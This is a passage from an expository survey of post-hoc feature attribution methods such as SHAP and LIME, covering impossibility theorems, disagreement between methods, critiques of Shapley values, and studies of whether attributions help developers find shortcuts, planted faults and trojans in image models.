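Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to refuting methods by counterexample. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will always be wrong on some inputs. They wanted faithfulness to be judged by degree instead. A method could be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one region of inputs but not another. Their objection is fair, and it applies to the many formal critiques of SHAP that are counterexamples. But a counterexample is still useful if it shows which question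 the scores can't be used to answer.

Even a fully faithful explanation describes only the model, so a correct account of the pneumonia model could still mislead a reader about asthma. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) argues that accurate predictions and faithful explanations together can support hypotheses about the world only if scientists also have outside evidence.

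### Faithful about what?

Suppose a model has one feature, f(x) = x, where x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its average output is 0. SHAP scores must add up to the output minus the average, so the model's only feature gets the whole difference. At x = 0 that score is 0 − 0 = 0, although changing x to 1 or −1 would change the output.

The same thing can happen at Dana's bank. Suppose again that the model is a weighted sum that subtracts 0.01 for each percentage point of debt ratio, and that the average ratio is 29%. An applicant with a ratio of 29% gets a score of zero for her debts, but if she borrowed more and her ratio rose to 39%, her predicted chance of repaying would fall by 0.10.

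The zero isn't a calculation error. It is the right answer to one of several questions that a reader might have:

| Question about f(x) = x at x = 0 | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the output respond to a small change in the input? | It changes by the same amount |
| How far does this input put the output from the average? | It doesn't |
| Does the model use the feature in its computation? | Yes, and it uses nothing else |

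A reader who takes the zero as an answer to either of the other questions will be wrong about the model. Anyone who calls an attribution "faithful" therefore needs to state which question it answers, just as anyone who reports a SHAP score needs to state the background distribution.

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and here it correctly gives 1. But people seldom care about very small changes. Dana might want to know what would happen if paying off her car loan cut her ratio from 46% to 35%. If the model were made of decision trees, she would learn nothing from the gradient, which is zero almost everywhere because the output doesn't change until an input crosses a threshold. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that feature attribution often measures local sensitivity, which need not be the effect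 of a change that matters to a person. They work for Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models and so gains if customers lose faith in post-hoc explanations, but the car loan example shows that the distinction is real.

LIME and KernelSHAP can't show how a model computes its output internally, because they can't distinguish two networks that give the same output for every possible input but compute it differently.

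### When a score is no better than a guess

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that the problem goes well beyond f(x) = x. Its theorem covers attribution methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up as they do in Dana's table, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of models equal the sums of the individual models' scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

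The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of possible models, meaning that a model can bend one way near the input and be adjusted elsewhere to compensate. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models don't.

Suppose a user sees only the SHAP score at x = 0 and has to say whether raising the feature to 1 would raise the output. The model could be either of these:

| Model | Output at −1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Average | SHAP score at 0 | Does the output rise? |
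|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| f(x) = −x | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The two models have the same scores, so any rule that turns scores into answers must answer "yes" with the same probability p for both. The rule is then right about f(x) = x with probability p and right about f(x) = −x with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any rule. A user would do just as well by ignoring the scores and answering "yes" at random with probability p.

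Bilodeau and colleagues state this in general terms, as a hypothesis test. The user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves and a rule for answering it from the attribution. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering "yes" when that is correct, and its specificity is its chance of answering "no" when that is correct. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. Random guessing gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule is guaranteed to exceed that total if the attribution method is complete and linear and the class of models is rich enough.

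Scores other than zero have the same defect. At x = 1, the model f(x) = x gets a score of 1, and lowering the input to 0 lowers the output. A model that outputs −3, 2 and 1 at inputs of −1, 0 and 1 has the same average of 0 and the same output at x = 1, so it also gets a score of 1 there. But lowering its input from 1 to 0 raises the output to 2. If the user knew that the model was a straight line, a score of 1 at x = 1 would identify the model, because only one line with an average of 0 passes through (1, 1). The average restricts a model from a richer class much less.

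The paper applies the result to three tasks: describing how the model behaves near an input, detecting whether it relies on spurious features, and finding changes that would alter a decision. These tasks cover much of what the developer and Dana want.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP scores misdescribe Dana's model. In many trained models, a large negative score may well mark a feature whose improvement would help. But the user can't tell from the score whether her model is one of these. She needs to know more about the model or run it again.

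Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model again on suitably changed inputs. They argue that once the user has defined her task, this can outperform many more complex attribution methods. In the table, one run at x = 1 gives the answer. If Dana asks what a debt ratio of 35% would do for her, the bank can enter 35% and read the result. A developer who suspects the branch code can change it for a few hundred applicants and count how many decisions change.

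Querying the model directly works only for someone who can run it and already has a question. A developer with 60 features and no suspicions might still use attributions to decide what to test. The theorem doesn't rule that out, as long as she treats a high score as a reason to run a test and doesn't take a low score as proof that a feature is harmless. Such queries can also involve impossible inputs, as interventional SHAP does. The bank would have to ask whether anyone could have a debt ratio of 35% with everything else in Dana's file unchanged.

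### What an explanation rules out

A user could accept that SHAP doesn't answer her particular question and still expect it to reveal something about the model. Günther and colleagues tested this weaker expectation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (also circulated as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*). They start with the set F of all functions the model could be, given what the user already knows. The prediction for an input x₀ rules out every function with a different output there. The explanation then rules out every function that would have received a different explanation. How informative the explanation is depends on how much the remaining functions can still vary.

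They measure that freedom by Rademacher complexity. Draw n inputs at random, label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and see how closely the best function in the set can match the labels:

R(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ, and E is the average over the random draws. A set with more freedom fits random labels better. An explanation is informative if it makes this number strictly smaller than when the user knew only the prediction.

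Faithfulness alone doesn't meet this standard. Suppose a bank explains that the model's output for Dana was 0.45 because it was 0.45. That explanation is accurate, but it rules out nothing that the prediction hadn't already.

The main result about SHAP is that its scores are never informative for decision trees with no limit on depth. Interventional SHAP scores for an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the one being explained. If the features are continuous, a random sample will contain nobody with exactly Dana's income or exactly her debt ratio. A deep enough tree can put each sampled person in a leaf so small that it contains nobody who shares a value with her. The tree can then give these people any outputs without changing her scores, by adjusting its outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same. So we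 can't infer anything from Dana's scores about how the model treats other applicants in the sample.

The result holds even for generalised additive models, which seem ideal for SHAP. Such a model adds up one curve per feature, and interventional SHAP gives the exact height of each curve, relative to its average, at the applicant's value. But if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, knowing the height at a debt ratio of 46% doesn't help predict the height at 47%.

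Günther and colleagues also found conditions under which explanations do carry information:

- **Simple models.** SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients are informative if the model's slope is limited and can't change too quickly.
- **Stable explanations.** A gradient becomes informative for models of limited slope if it comes with a guarantee of how little the gradient varies within a given distance of the input.
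- **Statements about a region.** A rule such as "everyone with a debt ratio above 45% and at least two late payments is refused" is informative for trees of any depth if it has no exceptions. So is a counterfactual that gives the *nearest* input with a different outcome, because everyone closer must get the same decision.

The last condition is hard to meet in practice. Software for counterfactuals usually looks for a nearby input with a different outcome and doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest. The paper proves that these weaker counterfactuals are also uninformative for complex models.

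Calling a method "informative" in this sense can mean very little. A model that adds up 100 trees of depth 6 is equivalent to one tree with a depth of at most 600. Because that depth is limited, SHAP is formally informative about the model. But the proof for trees of depth K uses a sample of at least 2^K inputs, and 2^600 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The framework doesn't yet measure *how much* information an explanation carries, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

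The negative result has limits too. It assumes continuous features, but Dana's branch code and number of late payments aren't continuous. Many applicants share her three late payments, so her scores depend on how the model treats those applicants. SHAP is provably informative for models that are constant on each cell of a known grid. The result also assumes that the user knows only that the model is a tree, whereas a developer usually knows how she trained it and has seen it perform well on test data. But an outsider who receives only a list of scores knows about as little as the theorem assumes. Günther and colleagues therefore doubt that current local explanations are fit for audits unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable.

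These proofs assume that the software calculates the scores exactly, and they hold even if the provider is honest. A dishonest provider can also shape a model so that its attributions look harmless. Partly for this reason, *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many queries outsiders would need to check explanations they don't trust.

### When methods disagree

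In practice, people who use attributions often find that two methods explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

The interviewees didn't mind that the numbers differed, and all but one thought that scores from different methods weren't comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten, what order they came in, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If the top three features from SHAP and LIME for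 Dana both include her debts and her late payments but differ on the third, their agreement is 2/3. The researchers tested six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data.

They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. One interviewee recalled two explanations of a loan refusal. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second, and the interviewee would have trusted the prediction only with the first. Judging by plausibility in this way would favour the first explanation even if the model treated bankruptcy as a good sign.

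Two explanations can have opposite signs and both be right. Suppose a lender's model adds a surcharge, in percentage points, to an applicant's interest rate. Members of a guarantee scheme pay a flat surcharge, while for everyone else it depends on whether they own their home:

| | Homeowner | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| In the scheme | 1 | 1 |
| Outside the scheme | 0 | 4 |

A homeowner in the scheme pays a surcharge of 1, and two methods can correctly give her membership opposite signs. The first switches off her membership and keeps everything else the same. Her surcharge would then fall to 0, so this method reports that membership *adds* 1. The second compares members with the whole population. Members pay 1, and the average is 1.5 because the four groups are equally large, so this method reports that membership *subtracts* 0.5.

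*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients, all fit a simple function to the model around an input. They differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit, which explains much of their disagreement. No single method can be best for every neighbourhood, so the user has to decide which neighbourhood matters to her.

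Methods that look very different can also be equivalent. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, describes earlier work on SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, and a version of LIME for continuous data. The two give the same explanation on average if they use the same normally distributed noise. A developer who saw them agree in that case would have no more evidence than if she had run one of them twice.

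Some disagreement is only sampling noise, which can make two features with close scores swap places between runs. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) offers tests of whether the top features and their order would hold up with high probability if the sampling were repeated. These tests are worth running before worrying about a conflict between methods, but they can't resolve one like the conflict over the surcharge, where each answer is exact.

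*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead, by adding agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, with a weight the developer chooses. The paper takes no position on whether the explanations are good and treats them as one signal among several for checking a model. Agreement would spare developers from having to choose between conflicting explanations, and if it came from a simpler model, the explanations might also become more informative. But two methods can agree and both mislead. With a baseline of 0, any complete method gives x a score of zero for f(x) = x at x = 0, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly there, even though the output depends on x.

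### Critiques of Shapley values and attempts at repair

Other critics argue that Shapley's formula itself is the wrong tool. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that each fix for SHAP's mathematical problems brings further complications, such as a need for causal reasoning, and that Shapley values don't suit what people want from explanations.

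One difficulty is that the scores have to add up even when the model doesn't work by adding. The loan model approves an applicant only if she meets all three conditions. A second model could instead output the share of the conditions she meets. With a baseline applicant who meets none, both models give a successful applicant three scores of 1/3. But if she loses her job and no longer meets one condition, the first model's output falls to 0 and the second's to 2/3. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar et al., 2021) proposes calculating what the scores leave out. This remainder is zero for the second model but not for the first, so a reader could use it to detect a joint effect that the scores hide.

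Huang and Marques-Silva make a more direct criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. They then construct classifiers for which the exact SHAP score is zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one.

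The surcharge model shows how this happens. For the homeowner in the scheme, membership alone guarantees a surcharge of 1, and owning a home makes no difference. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can become known:

| Order | Effect of membership | Effect of owning a home |
|---|---|---|
| Membership first | 1.5 → 1, or −0.5 | 1 → 1, or 0 |
| Home first | 0.5 → 1, or +0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5, or −1 |
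| Average (SHAP score) | 0 | −0.5 |

So SHAP gives all the credit to the feature that has no effect on her surcharge and none to the feature that determines it. The usual dispute over whether to use interventional or conditional SHAP doesn't matter here, because the two features are independent and both versions give the same values.

These scores are correct averages, and Huang and Marques-Silva tested them against a different question. But a reader who ranks features by the size of their scores, as most of the data scientists in the disagreement study did, would still conclude that the woman's home mattered more than her membership. The critics' standard is also demanding, since a feature can strongly affect an output without guaranteeing it. And small constructed examples show that such ranking errors are possible, but not how common they are in the models that banks and hospitals use.

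In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), the critics Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva propose a repair. They keep Shapley's formula but change the value function v(S), which Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem leaves open. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. For the homeowner in the scheme, membership then gets a score of 1 and owning a home gets 0.

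The repaired scores no longer show that her surcharge is below average, or whether a feature pushed it up or down. If the output is a finely graded probability, almost no set of features short of the full list will guarantee it exactly, so someone has to decide how close counts as the same. If a guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of the other features, it depends on how the model treats combinations that no real person has, which is the old objection to interventional SHAP.

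Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, agree that SHAP and LIME can fail to detect locally important features even when the features are independent and the calculations are exact. Instead of scoring each input separately, their method, R-LOCO, divides the inputs into regions where similar features matter and measures importance within each region. An applicant's explanation comes from the region she belongs to. In the surcharge model, the members of the scheme would make a natural region, and among them owning a home has no effect. Amoukou and Brunel report that this gives more faithful and stable attributions while keeping detail that an explanation of the whole model would lose. But the reader has to know how the method drew the regions, because a region that mixed members with non-members would bring back the misleading comparison.

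## Do attributions help developers find faults in a model?

An attribution method can mislead people about a small constructed model and still be good for finding faults in real ones. Attribution methods have a reputation as debugging tools because of a few cases where they seem to have found such faults. In the most famous case, from the LIME paper, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

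### The husky in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made this classifier bad by training it on 20 photographs chosen so that all the wolves were in snow and none of the huskies were. On 60 more photographs, it output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and asked again:

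| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the fault was very easy to spot. Nearly half the students had already named the snow from the predictions alone, and answering the same questions a second time may have made some of the others look harder. The students also saw only a bad model, so the experiment can't show whether LIME's explanations would have made them distrust a good one.

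Whether LIME finds the snow depends on how it switches off a patch. *LIMEtree* (2020), which proposes a variant of LIME, considers the case where LIME fills each patch with its own average colour. A patch of snow becomes off-white and still looks like snow, so the model's output may hardly change. The paper concludes that this casts doubt on what LIME's explanation suggests about the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues had better evidence than the explanation because they had built the fault in and checked it on 60 photographs, but a developer who didn't already know about the snow would have only the explanation.

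### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides a more realistic case. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that such networks relied mostly on things other than the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to be suspicious before they computed any attributions. The published models had learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources would predict the label perfectly. They built a similar dataset with 408 positive images, taken largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. They trained a network on this dataset, and its predictive performance fell by half when they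 tested it on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The performance of simpler models fell as much. The gap also remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

So they knew that something was wrong, but not which features were responsible. To find out, they used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of one. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should. But they also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders, all of which differed between the two sources.

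The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, but also often added or removed the side markers.

Finally, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and reran the model. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds.

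The saliency maps were useful here because the researchers might have studied the drop in performance for a long time without thinking of shoulders. But the maps only supplied candidates, and the edited images showed that the model depended on them. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports similar maps, which highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. It describes these only as *possible* shortcuts, which is appropriate when a highlight is the only evidence.

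DeGrave and colleagues also gave a good reason not to rely only on tests at other hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam just as well in images from new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both the training images and the new ones, a model can use it as a shortcut and still pass the test.

### Tests with planted faults

Famous cases in which attributions exposed a fault are a biased sample, because people rarely publish the cases in which attributions revealed nothing. A fairer test is to plant a known fault and see which methods reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, testing 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four kinds of fault.

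In one test, researchers trained a model on images in which they had pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The model classified empty skies as "bird" and empty forests as "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The researchers then compared each method's heatmaps with ones that put all the weight on the background, using a measure of visual similarity that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58. Against a more realistic target, based on the heatmap for the background alone, LIME scored 0.88 and KernelSHAP 0.78. Most of the other methods did about as well, so attributions can reveal this kind of fault.

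They were much less use for the others:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. For a mislabelled image, the heatmap looked much the same as the one from a model trained with the correct label, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. A developer couldn't pick out the bad examples by looking.
- **Damaged weights.** The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the layers nearest the output. Several methods that change how signals pass backwards through the network, such as Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same heatmaps as before. LIME and SHAP are not in that group.
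- **The wrong kind of input.** A picture of clothing could get a similar-looking heatmap from a model trained on clothing and from one trained on something else entirely. The rankings of the pixels had almost nothing in common for most methods, but a person looking at a heatmap sees the overall shape and not the rankings.

The study then had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With heatmaps from plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the model with the background fault. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said the faulty model's heatmap didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

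Participants rejected the models with wrong labels or damaged weights much more firmly, but they did so by looking at the predictions. Someone who can recognise a beagle can tell that "poodle" is wrong without a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on attributions when they can't judge the answer themselves.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Developers can use a heatmap to check for a fault they have in mind, such as a model's use of the background, but they also hope to find faults they haven't thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal such faults, using three artificial signals: a small text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For example, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of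 all the children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model to estimate bone age. They called a model faulty if adding the signal to other images switched the prediction to the class paired with that signal more than 85% of the time, and sound if no signal did so more than 10% of the time.

The study tested four gradient-based attribution methods, but not LIME or SHAP. When an image contained the tag, the faulty models' heatmaps highlighted it, but they did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone who knew about it. A heatmap can show that a region matters but not which of its properties matters, and blur has no obvious location.

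The false alarms are a bigger problem. The researchers also put the tag on images and gave them to *sound* models, which did not rely on it. These numbers give the similarity of the heatmaps to an ideal one that highlights only the tag:

| Task and method | Faulty model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age, plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Dog breeds, plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
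| Dog breeds, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

In the dog-breed task, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more for models that didn't rely on it than for models that did. A developer who saw a heatmap from either kind of model would probably report a fault.

To simulate a fault that nobody suspects, the researchers compared heatmaps from faulty and sound models on images without the tag. They concluded that the methods would not alert a developer to the fault. For most of the methods, the measurements support this only weakly, because the similarity between the heatmaps was often below 0.4, which by the paper's own rule of thumb means that they looked rather different. A simpler reason to accept the conclusion is that a developer normally has no second model to compare with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

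But this way of setting up the problem is also pessimistic, because a tag common enough in the training data to corrupt the model will usually be on some of the images a developer looks at. In the COVID-19 study, the markers were on the X-rays, and the saliency maps highlighted them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score any type of explanation on its ability to detect unknown spurious correlations, and argues that some may be effective. Even then, a developer would have to notice the difference that the score measures and understand what it means.

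The 2022 study included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. The participants rated models on the same scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
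| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw no explanation gave the faulty model the same median rating as the sound one. SmoothGrad lowered the faulty model's rating by a point to 3, the middle of the scale, a statistically significant difference from the group without explanations. That is some help, but a company trying to keep a bad model out of a hospital needs a clearer rejection. Only the concept test led people to reject the faulty model, and only after a warning. It measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as "tag", so it suits people who already know what they are worried about.

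Adebayo and colleagues therefore give narrow advice. To confirm that a model uses a visible signal, a developer should compute attributions on inputs that contain the signal, for the class the signal is supposed to indicate. Because sound models often produced the same highlights, she should also change the signal and see whether the prediction changes.

### Planted trojans

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted a stronger kind of fault called a trojan, which is a hidden association between a trigger and an output. One of their trojans made a network classify almost any image containing a smiley emoji as a bullfrog. To create it, they pasted the emoji onto one in every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. Their four trojans of this kind worked on 92% to 98% of the images they were meant to affect.

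They ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing a trigger and measured how closely each heatmap matched the trigger's position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, a simple filter that finds sharp changes in brightness without using the model. Only one method, occlusion, consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, a sampling version of Shapley values and three other methods were modestly better than it on average, but KernelSHAP was not.

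Occlusion covers one part of the image after another and records how much the output changes. It is about the simplest method on the list and is close to the direct queries that the impossibility theorems support. It had an advantage in this test because the trigger was a compact patch. Casper and colleagues note that it works poorly on very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that matter together.

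A heatmap that matches the whole trigger poorly could still be useful, since a bright spot in the middle of the emoji might be enough to alert someone. But the test also favored the methods in two ways. Trojans tend to be stronger associations than the faults that models pick up naturally, and the researchers gave the methods images that already contained the trigger. A developer who sees a model label a photograph of a wallet with a smiley on it as a bullfrog already has most of the evidence.

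To find triggers that aren't in the available data, Casper and colleagues tested methods that generate images from scratch to provoke a given output. When people had to identify the trigger from eight options, they averaged no more than 50% correct with any single method, compared with 12.5% for guessing. These methods try to discover unknown triggers, a harder problem that attributions can't address, but they don't yet do it well. Casper and colleagues also credit attributions with one real use in debugging. Earlier work used them to guide searches for small changes to a text that would make a language model fail.

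### High scores for features that carry no information

False alarms can occur even when the attribution is exact and the model is perfect. Suppose a clinic weighs patients in their clothes, and also records what the clothes weigh. Let y be how far a patient's own weight is above the average, and n how far the clothes are above the average for clothes. Both have a mean of zero, and they are independent. The model has two features:

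x₁ = y + n (the reading on the scale)

x₂ = n (the weight of the clothes)

The best model for predicting y is x₁ − x₂, which is always exactly right. For a patient with y = 1 and n = 2, the features are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and the model outputs 1. Each interventional SHAP score is a feature's weight times its distance from its average, which gives 3 for the scale and −2 for the clothes.

The clothes get a large score, even though heavily dressed people are no lighter or heavier than anyone else. A developer would be wrong to take the −2 as a sign that the model had learned a spurious link between clothing and body weight, and removing the feature would make the model less accurate. If y and n have equal variance, the best linear prediction from the scale alone is x₁/2, which gives this patient 1.5 instead of 1.

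Conditional SHAP reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose y and n are also normally distributed. The expected output is 0 if we know only the clothes, 1.5 if we know only the scale, and 1 if we know both. Adding the clothes therefore changes the expected output by 0 if they come first and by −0.5 if they come second, so their attribution is the average, −0.25. The scale's attribution is 1.25.

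A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. It is independent of the label but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on suppressors going back to a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. Haufe's group, several of whose members also worked on the 2026 paper, found that popular attribution methods systematically give importance to suppressors. In 2022, Wilming, Haufe and others proposed as a minimum requirement that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label.

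That requirement makes sense for someone looking for spurious correlations, or for a scientist who wants to know what is related to a disease, but it is wrong for describing the model. The model subtracts the weight of the clothes and will fail if the clinic stops recording it, so a score of zero would hide a real dependence. However, the developer can't learn from the score why the model depends on that weight. Clark and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts reoffending and uses race only to remove its influence on the other inputs. They argue that this may be desirable, yet an auditor who saw a large score for race would probably conclude the opposite.

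### Watermarks and bright pixels

Clark and colleagues tested whether attributions mostly reflect what a model has learned or just what stands out in the image. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained networks on three versions of them. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to tell them apart. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

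The first kind of network learned the shortcut. Its score for ranking dogs above cats (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. An attribution method that finds faults well should therefore highlight the watermark much more for this network than for the others.

The five methods tested, which included Gradient SHAP and Integrated Gradients, barely distinguished networks for which the watermark was a clue from those for which it was not. The watermark's area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was in a test image, however the network had been trained, and about the average when it was absent. Across all three kinds of network, the watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's importance. The difference in training between networks for which the watermark was a clue and those for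 which it was not explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark got the most importance in the networks trained on images without it.

The researchers then reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, and trained the networks again. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. This is likely because Gradient SHAP, like Integrated Gradients, multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from a baseline value, and a baseline of zero means black in one encoding and white in the other.

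Clark and colleagues conclude that low-level properties of the image dominate these attributions, largely independently of the model. The claim that the model matters so little is too strong. A watermark may disrupt the predictions of a network trained without watermarks, and theirs did lose some accuracy when watermarks appeared. A network trained on uninformative watermarks may use those pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal. Some of the highlights could therefore be faithful. But this doesn't help a developer, who will see a highlighted watermark whether or not the model has the fault she is looking for.

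The paper uses this result to question a well-known success of attribution methods. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that an attribution method had exposed a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The watermark was indeed more common on the horse pictures. But in Clark and colleagues' experiments, the same method with the same settings also highlighted watermarks that were unrelated to the label, so the highlight alone was weaker evidence than it seemed.

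The experiments used only images, one type of network and default settings. They didn't include LIME or KernelSHAP, which switch features off instead of using gradients. A table like Dana's also has no bright edges. Suppressor variables are the more relevant worry for a bank.

### From finding a fault to fixing it

If an explanation helps a developer repair a model, that is better evidence of its usefulness than a convincing heatmap. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a test in which people look at explanations of a faulty model and suggest changes. The researchers then retrain the model and credit the explanations with any improvement in its test performance.

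Ribeiro and colleagues had already run such an experiment with their classifier of posts about atheism and Christianity. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of the web pages they collected, 819 on each subject. A version trained after they had removed many of the misleading words by hand scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing by accuracy on held-out posts would therefore have favoured the original classifier, which did worse on the web pages. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who were not machine-learning experts, compared explanations of the two classifiers and were good at choosing the better one. They did best with LIME, although a much simpler method, which removes influential words one at a time, also worked well.

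To repair the worse classifier, ten workers each looked at ten posts with explanations of its predictions and marked words that it shouldn't use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the model, producing ten new classifiers. Five new workers then did the same for each of these, and a third round with five more workers per classifier resulted in 250 classifiers. Accuracy improved on the web pages, which the workers had never seen or heard of. Each chain of three workers took about 11 minutes, and removed about 200 words when LIME's selection procedure chose the posts.

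This was a success, and it comes closer to discovery than the husky experiment does, because the workers knew they were looking for bad words but hadn't been told which ones. However, no group worked without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to LIME. The task also suited LIME unusually well. LIME's explanation of a text names the words, anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and a word is easy to delete, whereas none of this is true of a blurred background in an X-ray.

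When developers can't simply delete a feature, they can add a penalty to the training objective for attributions that fall on parts of the input people have marked as irrelevant. The model may then learn to produce better-looking attributions while still depending somewhat on those parts. A comparison on new data, like the one with the web pages, would reveal this. DeGrave and colleagues recommended that hospitals collect X-rays from patients similar to those they will use the model on, and that researchers train models to predict how severe the signs of disease in the lungs are.

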